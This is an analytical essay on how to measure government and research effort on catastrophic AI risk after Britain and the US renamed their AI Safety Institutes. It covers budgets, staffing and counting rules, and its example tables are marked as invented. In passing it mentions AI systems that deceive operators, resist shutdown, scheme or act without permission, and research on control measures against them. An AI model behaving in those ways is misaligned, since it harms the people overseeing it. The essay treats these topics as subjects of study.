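# Measuring work on catastrophic AI risk after governments dropped the "AI safety" label

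## How "AI safety" became an official label and then lost favour

"AI safety" is a name for work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Researchers used it for years before governments adopted it in 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Department of Commerce renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies stayed open and went on testing whether AI models could help people build weapons or break into computer systems. Measuring this work by counting the institutes, papers, staff and grants that bear the name "AI safety" would therefore leave out both bodies after they were renamed.

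A count of this kind tracks a label, the name under which people present their work. The person counting usually wants to measure catastrophic-risk effort, which is the money, staff time and output directed at very large-scale AI harms, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, severe cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI systems. People can move the same work to a new label, which is relabelling, or keep the label and change the work. To tell which has happened, one has to know what the label originally covered, and "AI safety" always covered more than one thing.

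### What "safety" and "security" cover

Before the UK had an AI safety institute, its government wrote in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting it was about to host at Bletchley Park, that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It said the term was best understood as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological or economic. This broad sense covers biased hiring programs, floods of false news and self-driving cars that run red lights. But the government limited the summit to a narrower sense, close to catastrophic risk, which covered people misusing AI, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and humans losing control of advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums.

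The UK government kept the wide definition when it founded its institute. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four subjects for the institute's first tests: capabilities that could help a malicious user, such as skill in biology, chemistry or hacking; effects on society, including bias, privacy and persuasion; weaknesses in AI systems' safeguards; and loss of control. The US institute started with a similar mixture. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the US institute's tasks, along with safety testing of models.

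The word "security" implies an adversary. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, illustrates this by contrasting aviation safety, which deals with faulty machines, with airport security, which deals with attackers. English is unusual in having separate words for the two ideas. Chinese uses *ānquán* for both, so a Chinese ministry could not use that word to make the change of name that Britain made in 2025. The distinction matters most for loss of control, because an AI system may deceive its operators or resist shutdown without a human adversary. The Center feared that governments focused on misuse would neglect such failures.

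"AI security" also has an older technical meaning. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government defined it as protecting AI models and systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* all accepted that meaning but disagreed about what "safety" meant. The ministers who put "security" into the institute's name in 2025 were instead referring to the harm that people can do to the public with the help of AI. A search for "AI security" therefore returns a good deal of useful work on protecting chatbots from hackers, most of which is unrelated to pandemics.

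### Seven names in three and a half years

The first British team formed some months before it received the "AI safety" label. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said its job was to accelerate the country's capability in the technology, though it also mentioned "safe AI". The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'*. The AI Safety Institute followed on 2 November 2023, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the same taskforce made permanent. The research team and its chair, Ian Hogarth, moved to the institute, while the taskforce's other duties, such as finding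 uses for AI in public services, stayed in the ministry. A count of British "AI safety" bodies therefore rises from zero to one in November 2023, about four months after the team began to form.

On 1 November 2023 the US Department of Commerce announced that it would set up a new AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the lead in the government's efforts on "AI safety and trust", particularly in evaluating the most advanced models.

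The British label lasted fifteen months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, added a team on criminal misuse, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still the chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Neither statement fits the founding paper well, since that paper listed effects on society as one of the institute's four subjects. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had even invited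 grant applications on such topics.

Meyer also thought the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI running out of control. But in his next statement on the subject, a letter of 24 February to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. So on paper the renaming cut the part of the remit furthest from catastrophic risk, though it also added ordinary crime, which is not catastrophic risk either.

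The US government nearly kept "safety" in the name of its AI Safety Institute. On 29 May 2025 Axios, in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), reported that the administration would adopt that name within days, and that an early draft of the press release gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, on 3 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The trade outlet MeriTalk headlined its report *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would stay inside NIST and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. A keyword count for "AI safety" would have included the centre under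 the name reported in May, but would miss it under the final one.

The second American change removed "AI" too. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed almost the same tasks as Lutnick had in June 2025, with "SI" instead of "AI". Searches for "AI" may now miss the body, as searches for "AI safety" already did.

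### Why the word lost favour

On 11 February 2025, three days before the British renaming, the US vice president, JD Vance, told leaders at a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that "AI safety" was the title of a conference a couple of years earlier, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The Washington Times (2025) interpreted the speech as a new American position that put innovation ahead of fear. Vance also conceded that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) reported in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

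Vance also complained in Paris of "ideological bias" in AI, a complaint with a longer history. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a polite name for a left-wing social agenda. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched what he called Biden-era censorship around race and gender. Lutnick's statement in June returned to this theme. He complained of censorship "under the guise of national security", but then promised that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards. Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory.

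The suspicion had some basis. As Kraus concedes, people did sometimes use "AI safety" for work on misinformation, diversity and climate change, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting those three topics from NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. The broad definition of 2023 had let officials put every kind of worry under one label, so two years later an objection to any one of those worries could become an objection to the label. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, anticipated this in February 2025, when he told Axios he feared the public would treat AI safety as a censorship issue, as it had social media moderation. Yet little of the quarrel concerned weapons or cyberattacks, as Lutnick's own task list shows.

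The administration's dislike of the word "safety" extended beyond agency names. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, NIST told its partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. Such an instruction can change the terms used by people who never worked for an AI Safety Institute, and it gives anyone who depends on federal goodwill a reason to relabel existing work.

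Competition with China also pushed governments away from the "safety" label. Kraus recalls that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model, in January 2025, the release set off record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia and led one influential Trump donor to speak of a Sputnik moment. People who see AI development as a race associate "safety" with slowing down and "security" with winning. The Center for AI Policy attributed Britain's name change partly to the habit of treating technology as a form of national power.

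It is harder to say how much of the retreat Trump caused. Meyer read the British renaming as part of a strategy of aligning with Washington. The case for this rests on timing, which is suggestive, since Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration that same week. Kyle gave another reason in his letter, that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. Kraus also has a good counterexample to any account that begins with Trump's return. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose AI models, which France had proposed some eighteen months earlier. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and Mistral, a French company, had raised 105 million euros to build its own models. Industry, and governments with an industry to protect, had begun to tire of talk about risk a year before the American election.

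### Summits, the G7 and the network of institutes

The word "safety" also disappeared early from the titles of the international AI summits. The November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was the AI Safety Summit, but the next, in May 2024, was the AI Seoul Summit. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Going by titles alone, one would date the retreat to Seoul, but governments there were still actively discussing safety and signed a statement of intent on cooperation in "AI safety science".

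The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, dropped the substance of AI safety along with the word. Kraus searched the Statement on AI for Prosperity that its leaders issued in 2025 and found no use of "safety". In 2023 the same governments had produced a code of conduct under which AI developers were to test for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves. The 2025 statement contains nothing on AI-assisted biological threats, and its main concerns are the strain on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology. Counting the word and reading the document therefore lead to the same conclusion for the G7, which is not the case for the two institutes.

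The international network of such institutes dropped "safety" from its name later still. Nine countries and the European Union founded it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. After a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December 2025, lists the same ten members and names Britain as coordinator. The network was still using that name in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute reported on the network's Seoul meeting in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

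In May 2026 NIST took "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a forum that had grown to about 280 organisations. Its new task groups, listed in FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, include one on chemical and biological security and one on the bias and limitations of generative tools. The consortium therefore still covers both senses of "safety", including the concern with bias that had made the word unwelcome.

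The yearly assessment of advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit kept the "AI safety" label. Its second edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026 as the International AI Safety Report (2026). But the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, advised Europeans who wanted American cooperation, which it thought was still available, to present their proposals as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy rather than as AI safety initiatives.

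### The word in late 2026

Before the autumn of 2026, US officials tended to use the word "security". Trump's order of 2 June, for example, was titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (explained in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After reports of AI agents acting outside their operators' control, and calls for a worldwide slowdown, the administration returned to the subject of AI safety without using the label. On the day of the renaming order, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models pursue the aims their makers intend), to guard against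 cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to commission outside assessments. Its content makes it an AI safety agreement in the narrow sense. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days to study risks, opportunities and the proper federal response. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* interpreted this as a response to growing pressure from lawmakers and even company executives for stronger safeguards.

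Federal offices, meanwhile, moved further from the language of "AI safety". On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's existing programmes continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Journalists never stopped using the word "safety". The October report from CNA, a Reuters item, said that the US institute evaluates advanced models "for safety and capabilities". A November HeadTopics headline, *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, put the word back in the institute's name seventeen months after the government had removed it. Pollsters use the word too. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), cited a survey in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having the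 most advanced models, though it is unclear what respondents took "safety" to mean.

The evidence about legislators is thinner, and much of it predates the autumn. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", so state lawmakers were writing "safety" into statutes while federal officials were removing it from agency names. In June 2026 the newsletter Transformer published *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, which described a House draft requiring outside audits for catastrophic risk as the most serious "AI safety bill" yet. The draft's sponsors had named it the Great American AI Act. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that Tom's Hardware mentions would go further than most safety proposals by banning the development of superintelligence, which researchers use to mean AI that surpasses humans at every task. Nobody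 seems to have published a count of how often newspapers or members of Congress used "AI safety" before and after September 2026. Worry about AI's dangers has clearly returned to Washington, but there is no good evidence yet that people there have gone back to using the phrase.

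## Setting the counting rule, and how a label distorts the count

To measure whether catastrophic-risk effort has grown since 2023, an analyst has to decide what counts before looking at institutes' names. Otherwise, the analyst may unintentionally exclude the two that were renamed.

### Three counting rules

The simplest rule is to count whatever people present as "AI safety". This label rule is easy to apply, and two people who use it on the same database will get the same answer, since neither has to judge what the work is about. But it also counts a lot of work that isn't about catastrophic risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two large indexes of scholarly papers for AI terms combined with words beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed citations from eleven influential papers. This produced 2,783 papers, of which only 383, about one in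 seven, remained after screening, even under a broad definition of AI safety. The largest group of the 383 dealt with noise and outliers, which are errors and oddities in data that can make models go wrong. Only some discussed existential risk directly. The search worked well for its purpose, which was to show how broad the field is, but it would be a poor measure of work on pandemics or loss of control.

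An organisation rule counts everything done by the bodies on a list, even if their names change. Under this rule, the British taskforce of April 2023, the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute are one continuous entry. But the count then includes the institute's early research on bias and the work of its newer criminal misuse team, as well as its tests for weapons skills. It also misses relevant work at any body outside the list, such as a pandemic-preparedness office that has begun to study AI. Someone also has to update the list, and if they add new bodies for having "AI safety" in their names, the rule becomes a label rule for every body founded after the first year.

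A function rule counts a piece of work if it addresses AI-assisted weapons, severe cyberattacks or loss of human control, whatever the work is called. These three subjects match the frameworks in which leading AI companies set out which dangerous model abilities would oblige them to add safeguards. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, note that the frameworks differ in name and structure but converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. The British government drew almost the same boundary around the Bletchley summit. Silva and Oduro object to this boundary because it leaves out racial discrimination, and they point to two companies, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks do cover discriminatory harm. One can accept their criticism and still use the rule, provided the result is described as a count of work on catastrophic risk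 and not of work on all AI harms.

A function rule requires judgement, and different judgements can produce very different totals. Silva and Oduro used language models with written definitions to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and they call those definitions their main design decision. They found 2,182 safety papers, of which 14 were about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities, two about keeping control of models that may be untrustworthy, and one about biological risk. They treat these 28 papers as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk, which seems too low. To count as a safety paper, a paper had to be about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and the 398 papers on alignment training plausibly bear on loss of control. Counting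 all 2,182 would overstate the output, because much interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, has other uses.

The larger total is 78 times the smaller. Whoever writes a function rule therefore has to state in advance whether supporting work counts. The sensible course is to publish two totals, one for direct work and one for direct and supporting work combined, and to keep the boundary between the two kinds of work the same every year.

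### One event, several verdicts

The original meaning of "safety" can't settle how broadly to define "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare current usage with that of safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. They find that people have since extended the word to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing. Compared with the engineering usage, losing control of a superintelligence and biased hiring software are equally new additions.

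When the institutes were new, people argued about how broadly to define safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes a panel convened by the US National AI Advisory Committee, where some participants worried about expanding the definition for NIST's institute. Others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives without a broader definition. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, compared the broad definition to making the American workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and laid-off workers as well as physical injuries.

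The count depends on the choice of rule. Suppose an institute employs 100 researchers, 80 of them on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and 20 on bias. If it ends the work on bias and lets those 20 go, its safety work falls by 20% under a broad rule that includes bias, and doesn't change under a narrow rule that excludes it. If the institute instead moves the 20 to biological weapons, its safety work doesn't change under the broad rule and rises by 25% under the narrow one. So a critic who says that Britain cut its safety work in 2025 and a minister who says that the work did not change may agree on every fact about who works on what.

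The rule can also be too narrow. If it covered only misuse, the focus that worried the Center for AI Policy, the count would not change when an institute closed its research on models that deceive their operators. The rule therefore has to mention loss of control explicitly.

### Choosing a unit

The next choice is whether to count money, staff time, evaluations or publications. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which sets out the rules governments use to measure research, is useful here although it predates the AI safety institutes by eight years.

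Money is the broadest measure, since it pays for computing power and outside contractors as well as salaries. But a government budget contains several figures for the same thing. The OECD lists seven stages, from early forecasts, through the sums a legislature votes, to the sums departments commit and finally spend. It considers using the same stage throughout more important than which stage a country uses, because comparing one year's announcement with another year's spending produces a change that never happened. Under the manual's rules for budget statistics, a four-year project that a government budgets all at once counts entirely in the year of the budget, which makes funding in the next three years look low.

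General-purpose money is also easy to miscount. In the manual's example, a government gives universities a block grant of 100 and allots 30 of it according to the quality of their research. The universities may then spend 40 on research in one year and 20 in another. The research budget is 30 and research spending is 40 or 20, so it is always wrong to count the full 100. The £100 million that Britain announced for its Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023 poses the same problem, because safety was only part of the taskforce's job.

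Staff time measures the work more directly. The OECD defines full-time equivalents as the hours a person spends on research divided by the hours people conventionally work in the same period, so nobody can count for more than one FTE a year. Headcounts are less accurate, because counting only people whose main job is the research leaves out those who do it part-time, while counting everyone who spends any time on it exaggerates the total. The OECD's manual advises checking whether the contribution of anyone below 0.1 FTE, or about twenty working days a year, is large enough to matter.

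It also has a good principle for a subject whose names keep changing. Statisticians should classify staff as researchers, technicians or support workers by the tasks they perform, not by job title alone. By the same principle, an evaluator whose title changes from "AI safety researcher" to "AI security researcher" stays in the count. FTE does not measure computing power, so an institute that doubles its computing budget and keeps the same staff will show no growth.

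Evaluations are a main product of the government institutes, but they vary in size. A set of multiple-choice questions on virology and a month of attempts to break a model's safeguards may each count as one evaluation, and an institute may keep the results of both to itself. Publications are easy to find, but they leave out confidential testing and much of the work inside companies. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their focus on peer-reviewed research excluded many preprints and the online forums where part of the field discusses its ideas. Papers also come out months or years after the research, so a cut in staff this year may not show in publications until later. Full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) is probably the best single unit for comparing institutes across years, and reporting spending alongside it would help capture changes in computing and contracts.

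### Sharing out mixed work

Much of the relevant work has more than one purpose. A team that studies AI-assisted hacking may look at both petty fraud and attacks on power stations. In budget statistics, the OECD assigns the whole of such a project to its primary objective. If a defence ministry pays for research on fuel cells to power remote military sites, the money counts as defence, though the research is about energy. Countries may also record a secondary objective, which lets analysts test how much their totals depend on the choice of primary objective.

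Assigning whole projects to a single objective works well enough for a national research budget, where mistakes may average out over many projects. In a small field, the count can change sharply after a small shift in work. If a ten-person team cuts the share of its time spent on weapons from 55% to 45%, the count drops from ten FTE to zero, although only one person's worth of work has moved. Relabelling can also distort the count, because the OECD takes the objective from the funder's budget data, and officials may rewrite the descriptions in those data when a label changes.

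Dividing the work by staff time avoids both problems, since the same team then counts as 5.5 FTE in one year and 4.5 in the next. Where nobody has recorded staff time, a coarse scale is better than nothing. Silva and Oduro used a model to classify safety as a side note, an equal goal or the primary goal of each paper that passed a first screening as safety research. They dropped the 990 of 3,172 papers in which safety was a side note. A stricter count could give half weight to papers in which it was an equal goal.

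### From true effort to the labelled count

Let E be the true amount of catastrophic-risk effort in a year, as a perfect application of the function rule would measure it. Someone who searches for a label instead will find only part of E. Recall, r, is the share of the relevant work that the search finds, so the relevant work in the results amounts to E × r. Precision, p, is the share of the results that is relevant. If L is the labelled count, meaning everything the search finds, the relevant work in the results also amounts to L × p. Setting L × p equal to E × r and dividing by p gives:

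L = E × r / p

Dividing the second year's count by the first year's gives the growth that the count will show:

L2/L1 = (E2/E1) × (r2/r1) × (p1/p2)

The factor E2/E1 is true growth, and the remaining factor comes from changes in how people use the label. A count can be far too high or too low in both years and still give the right growth, as long as the ratio of recall (r) to precision (p) stays the same. Without estimates of r and p for each year, or a year counted under both the old label and the new one, nobody can calculate the true count E from the labelled count L.

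Recall and precision have to be measured in the same unit as the effort. A search that finds nine of ten relevant grants has a recall of 0.9 by number, but if the missing grant accounts for half the money, the search's recall by money is 0.5.

The following example is invented. The unit could be FTE or thousands of pounds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2: label in fashion | Year 3: label out of fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
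| True effort (E) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Recall (r) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Precision (p) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Relevant work found | 600 | 1,080 | 675 |
| Other work found | 150 | 720 | 225 |
| Labelled count (L) | 750 | 1,800 | 900 |

In year 2, people whose relevant work went by other names adopt the label, which raises recall. People doing other work also adopt it, which lowers precision. The count rises by 140% (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.33 = 2.4), while true effort rises by 20%. In year 3, both groups drop the label. The count falls by 50% (1.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5), while true effort rises by another 25%. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think the work had surged and then collapsed, although it grew steadily.

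Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they track an illness through its diagnoses or treatments. Støvring, Andersen and colleagues (2007), in *Counting drugs to understand the disease*, used prescriptions to follow diabetes among the 470,000 inhabitants of a Danish county. They calculated the true yearly trend in new cases by dividing the observed trend by the trend in detection, which corresponds to the recall factor in the formula above. The rate at which women began treatment rose by 4.8% a year. Since they did not know how detection had changed, they assumed that doctors detected 60% of new cases in 1994 and tried figures between 50% and 80% for 2003. Over that range, true growth was between about 1.6% and 6.9% a year, so diabetes was becoming more common even if detection had risen to 80%. Their formula has no precision factor, which is reasonable if nearly everyone who takes diabetes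 drugs has diabetes, but we cannot assume that nearly all work carrying a fashionable research label belongs under it.

Changes in recording can account for most of a trend. Recorded autism in Denmark rose by 400% between 1995 and 2010. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* cites an analysis of the national registers that attributed about 60% of the increase to changes in reporting practices.

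### Four ways for label and work to part

There are four ways a label can stop matching the work under it, and nobody can tell from the count alone which has happened. The figures here are also invented. Each case starts from year 1 of the earlier example, with a true effort of 1,000 and a count of 750.

| Case | True effort | Recall | Precision | Labelled count | Change in effort | Change in count |
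|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work stays and the label goes | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 450 | none | −40% |
| The label stays and the work goes | 700 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 750 | −30% | none |
| Other work borrows the label | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1,350 | none | +80% |
| The counter switches to a wider label | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3,500 | none | +367% |

When a government renames an institute but leaves its weapons tests alone, the same work continues without the label. In the table, half of the relevant work that the search used to find moves to another name. Recall halves, and precision also falls because the search still returns the same unrelated work. Someone who corrected only for recall would wrongly conclude that effort had grown by 20%.

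The opposite case is harder to notice. A centre keeps "AI safety" in its name while its staff move from testing AI models for weapons skills to improving customer-service chatbots. The count stays at 750 even though 30% of the effort on catastrophic risk has gone.

Researchers can borrow the "AI safety" label cynically or sincerely. Fearnley and Habli mention "safetywashing", passing off improvements in a model's general abilities as advances in safety. They also quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, which in 2023 urged the government to adopt an expansive definition of AI safety. The institute's list of harms ranged from self-driving car crashes to poor labour practices among the firms that supply AI developers. Under that definition, a researcher on either subject could use the label in good faith, which would raise the count just as safetywashing does.

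Counters can distort the count themselves by choosing a wider label. Once Britain had an AI Security Institute, it was natural to search for "security" to find it again. That search also picks up ordinary cybersecurity, such as work on passwords and company networks. It may still miss research on losing control of a system that nobody has attacked, since *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, classifies unintentional failures under safety. In the table, the wider label more than quadruples the count, and the search still misses 30% of the relevant work.

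### Why opposite errors need not cancel

In a single year, the relevant work missing from a count and the irrelevant work included in it can balance out. L equals E whenever recall equals precision, so if both are 0.7, the total is correct even though 30% of the items counted are irrelevant. But this balance is fragile. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that counting the items a classifier marks as relevant gives an overestimate if the classifier tends to wrongly accept more items than it wrongly rejects, and an underestimate in the reverse case. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that when the error rates stay constant, the count is unbiased at only one true share of relevant items.

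In another invented example, a search covers 10,000 papers a year, always finds 80% of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts 2% of the rest. If the number of relevant papers rises from 300 to 2,000, the search returns 434 papers in the early year and 1,760 in the later one. The errors cancel only when about 9% of the papers are relevant, so the first count is too high and the second is too low. Growth appears to be about fourfold when it is actually nearly sevenfold. The search's precision rises from 55% to 91% only because relevant papers become more common.

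Fashion distorts the count more, because it raises recall and lowers precision, and both changes push the count up. In year 2 of the three-year example, the two changes together doubled the count, on top of true growth. In year 3, both changes reversed and pushed the count down. The borrowers stopped using the label, which made that year's count cleaner but also made the fall steeper.

Correcting for precision but not recall leaves the trend wrong. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because one can read a random sample of what the search found. Recall is harder, because someone has to look through what the search did not find, and in a large database nearly all of that is irrelevant. Correcting for precision removes the borrowed work, but the relabelled work is still missing. In the three-year example this gives 600, 1,080 and 675, which is still a boom followed by a slump.

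The same example shows why a peak year makes a bad baseline. From year 2 to year 3, the labelled count falls by half while true effort rises by 25%. From year 1 to year 3, the count rises by 20% and true effort by 50%, so the count understates the growth but gets the direction right. For government work on AI safety, the tempting baseline is 2024, the only full calendar year in which the British and American institutes both carried the label. A count of names will be lower in 2025 and 2026, regardless of what work the institutes' staff did.

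## What the UK institute did before and after its new name

The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before its American counterpart. It stayed in the same ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and kept the initials AISI. DSIT has published yearly budgets for it since then. The government's announcements give little more than a lump sum for the earlier years, so they don't show whether spending rose or fell when the name changed.

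### Budget, staff and output since 2023

In the 2023/24 financial year (April to March), the money came from the £100 million that the government had announced for the taskforce, whose job went well beyond safety. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024/25 funding, an amount it did not state, every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

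DSIT (2025) gave the first yearly figure in April 2025, when it allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT called this "continued investment", which suggests that the budget had not changed much, but it gave no earlier figure. In June the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. In its plans of October 2025, DSIT (2025) divided this equally over the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The resulting £60 million a year is 9% less than the 2025/26 budget, and DSIT explained in a footnote that it would maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did in 2025/26.

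A year later, the finance minister, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not say how many years the money covers. If DSIT spreads it evenly over the three years from 2027/28, the yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. The US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British figures are all plans, and DSIT warns that its actual spending may differ.

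The staff figures begin earlier but are less precise. In February 2024 AISI reported that 23 new researchers had joined since October, and in May that its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put the technical staff at over 100. The team roughly tripled in under two years, if "researchers" and "technical staff" mean about the same thing. These are headcounts, not full-time equivalents. Neither count dates from close to the renaming in February 2025, so much of the growth may have come before it. The counts also don't show how many people worked on each risk.

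The institute tags many of its online posts by team or subject, which gives a rough picture of how it divides its work. The tags include red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses; control research, which looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its operators; and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting.

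| Financial year | Name | Planned budget | Staff | Main teams or subjects | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | Two taskforce names, then AI Safety Institute from November 2023 | Gap: £100m for the taskforce, with no yearly split | 23 new researchers, October to February | Gap: four planned test subjects, no list of teams | First tests of models before release |
| 2024/25 | AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute from 14 February 2025 | Gap: no sum in the founding paper | Over 30 technical researchers in May 2024; gap at the renaming | Safety cases, human influence, red team | Inspect testing software; interim international scientific report; joint tests with the US institute |
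| 2025/26 | AI Security Institute | £66m | Over 100 technical staff | Red team, control, human influence, criminal misuse | Trends report; tests for self-copying and misalignment; two rounds of outside grants |
| 2026/27 | AI Security Institute | £60m, plus any share of the extra £120m | Gap: no figure after "over 100" | Red team, chemical and biological, model transparency, human influence | Cyber tests of new models; studies of AI agents acting without permission |

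### What ministers changed in February 2025

When the UK government renamed the institute, it also shifted the institute's focus towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, would help the institute assess the risks of the most advanced AI.

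Some of this was not entirely new. The founding paper had already listed cybercrime among the subjects of the institute's first tests and committed the institute to drawing on experts from the defence and national security community. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the House of Commons science committee in a letter that the collaboration with the defence laboratory was already under way. It was meant to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, which serve both peaceful research and weapons.

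Excluding bias was a real change, at least on paper. In 2023 the government had planned tests for bias and suggested that the institute might build tools to search training data for it. Kyle now pointed to other parts of his department, which ran a Fairness Innovation Challenge for projects against discrimination and worked on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems before and during use. Anyone who counts bias as a safety problem would have to check the budgets for those programmes before concluding that Britain had cut its work on bias.

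Kyle also gave the institute more to do. In his letter, he said he had told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously but Britain needed to examine everyone's models.

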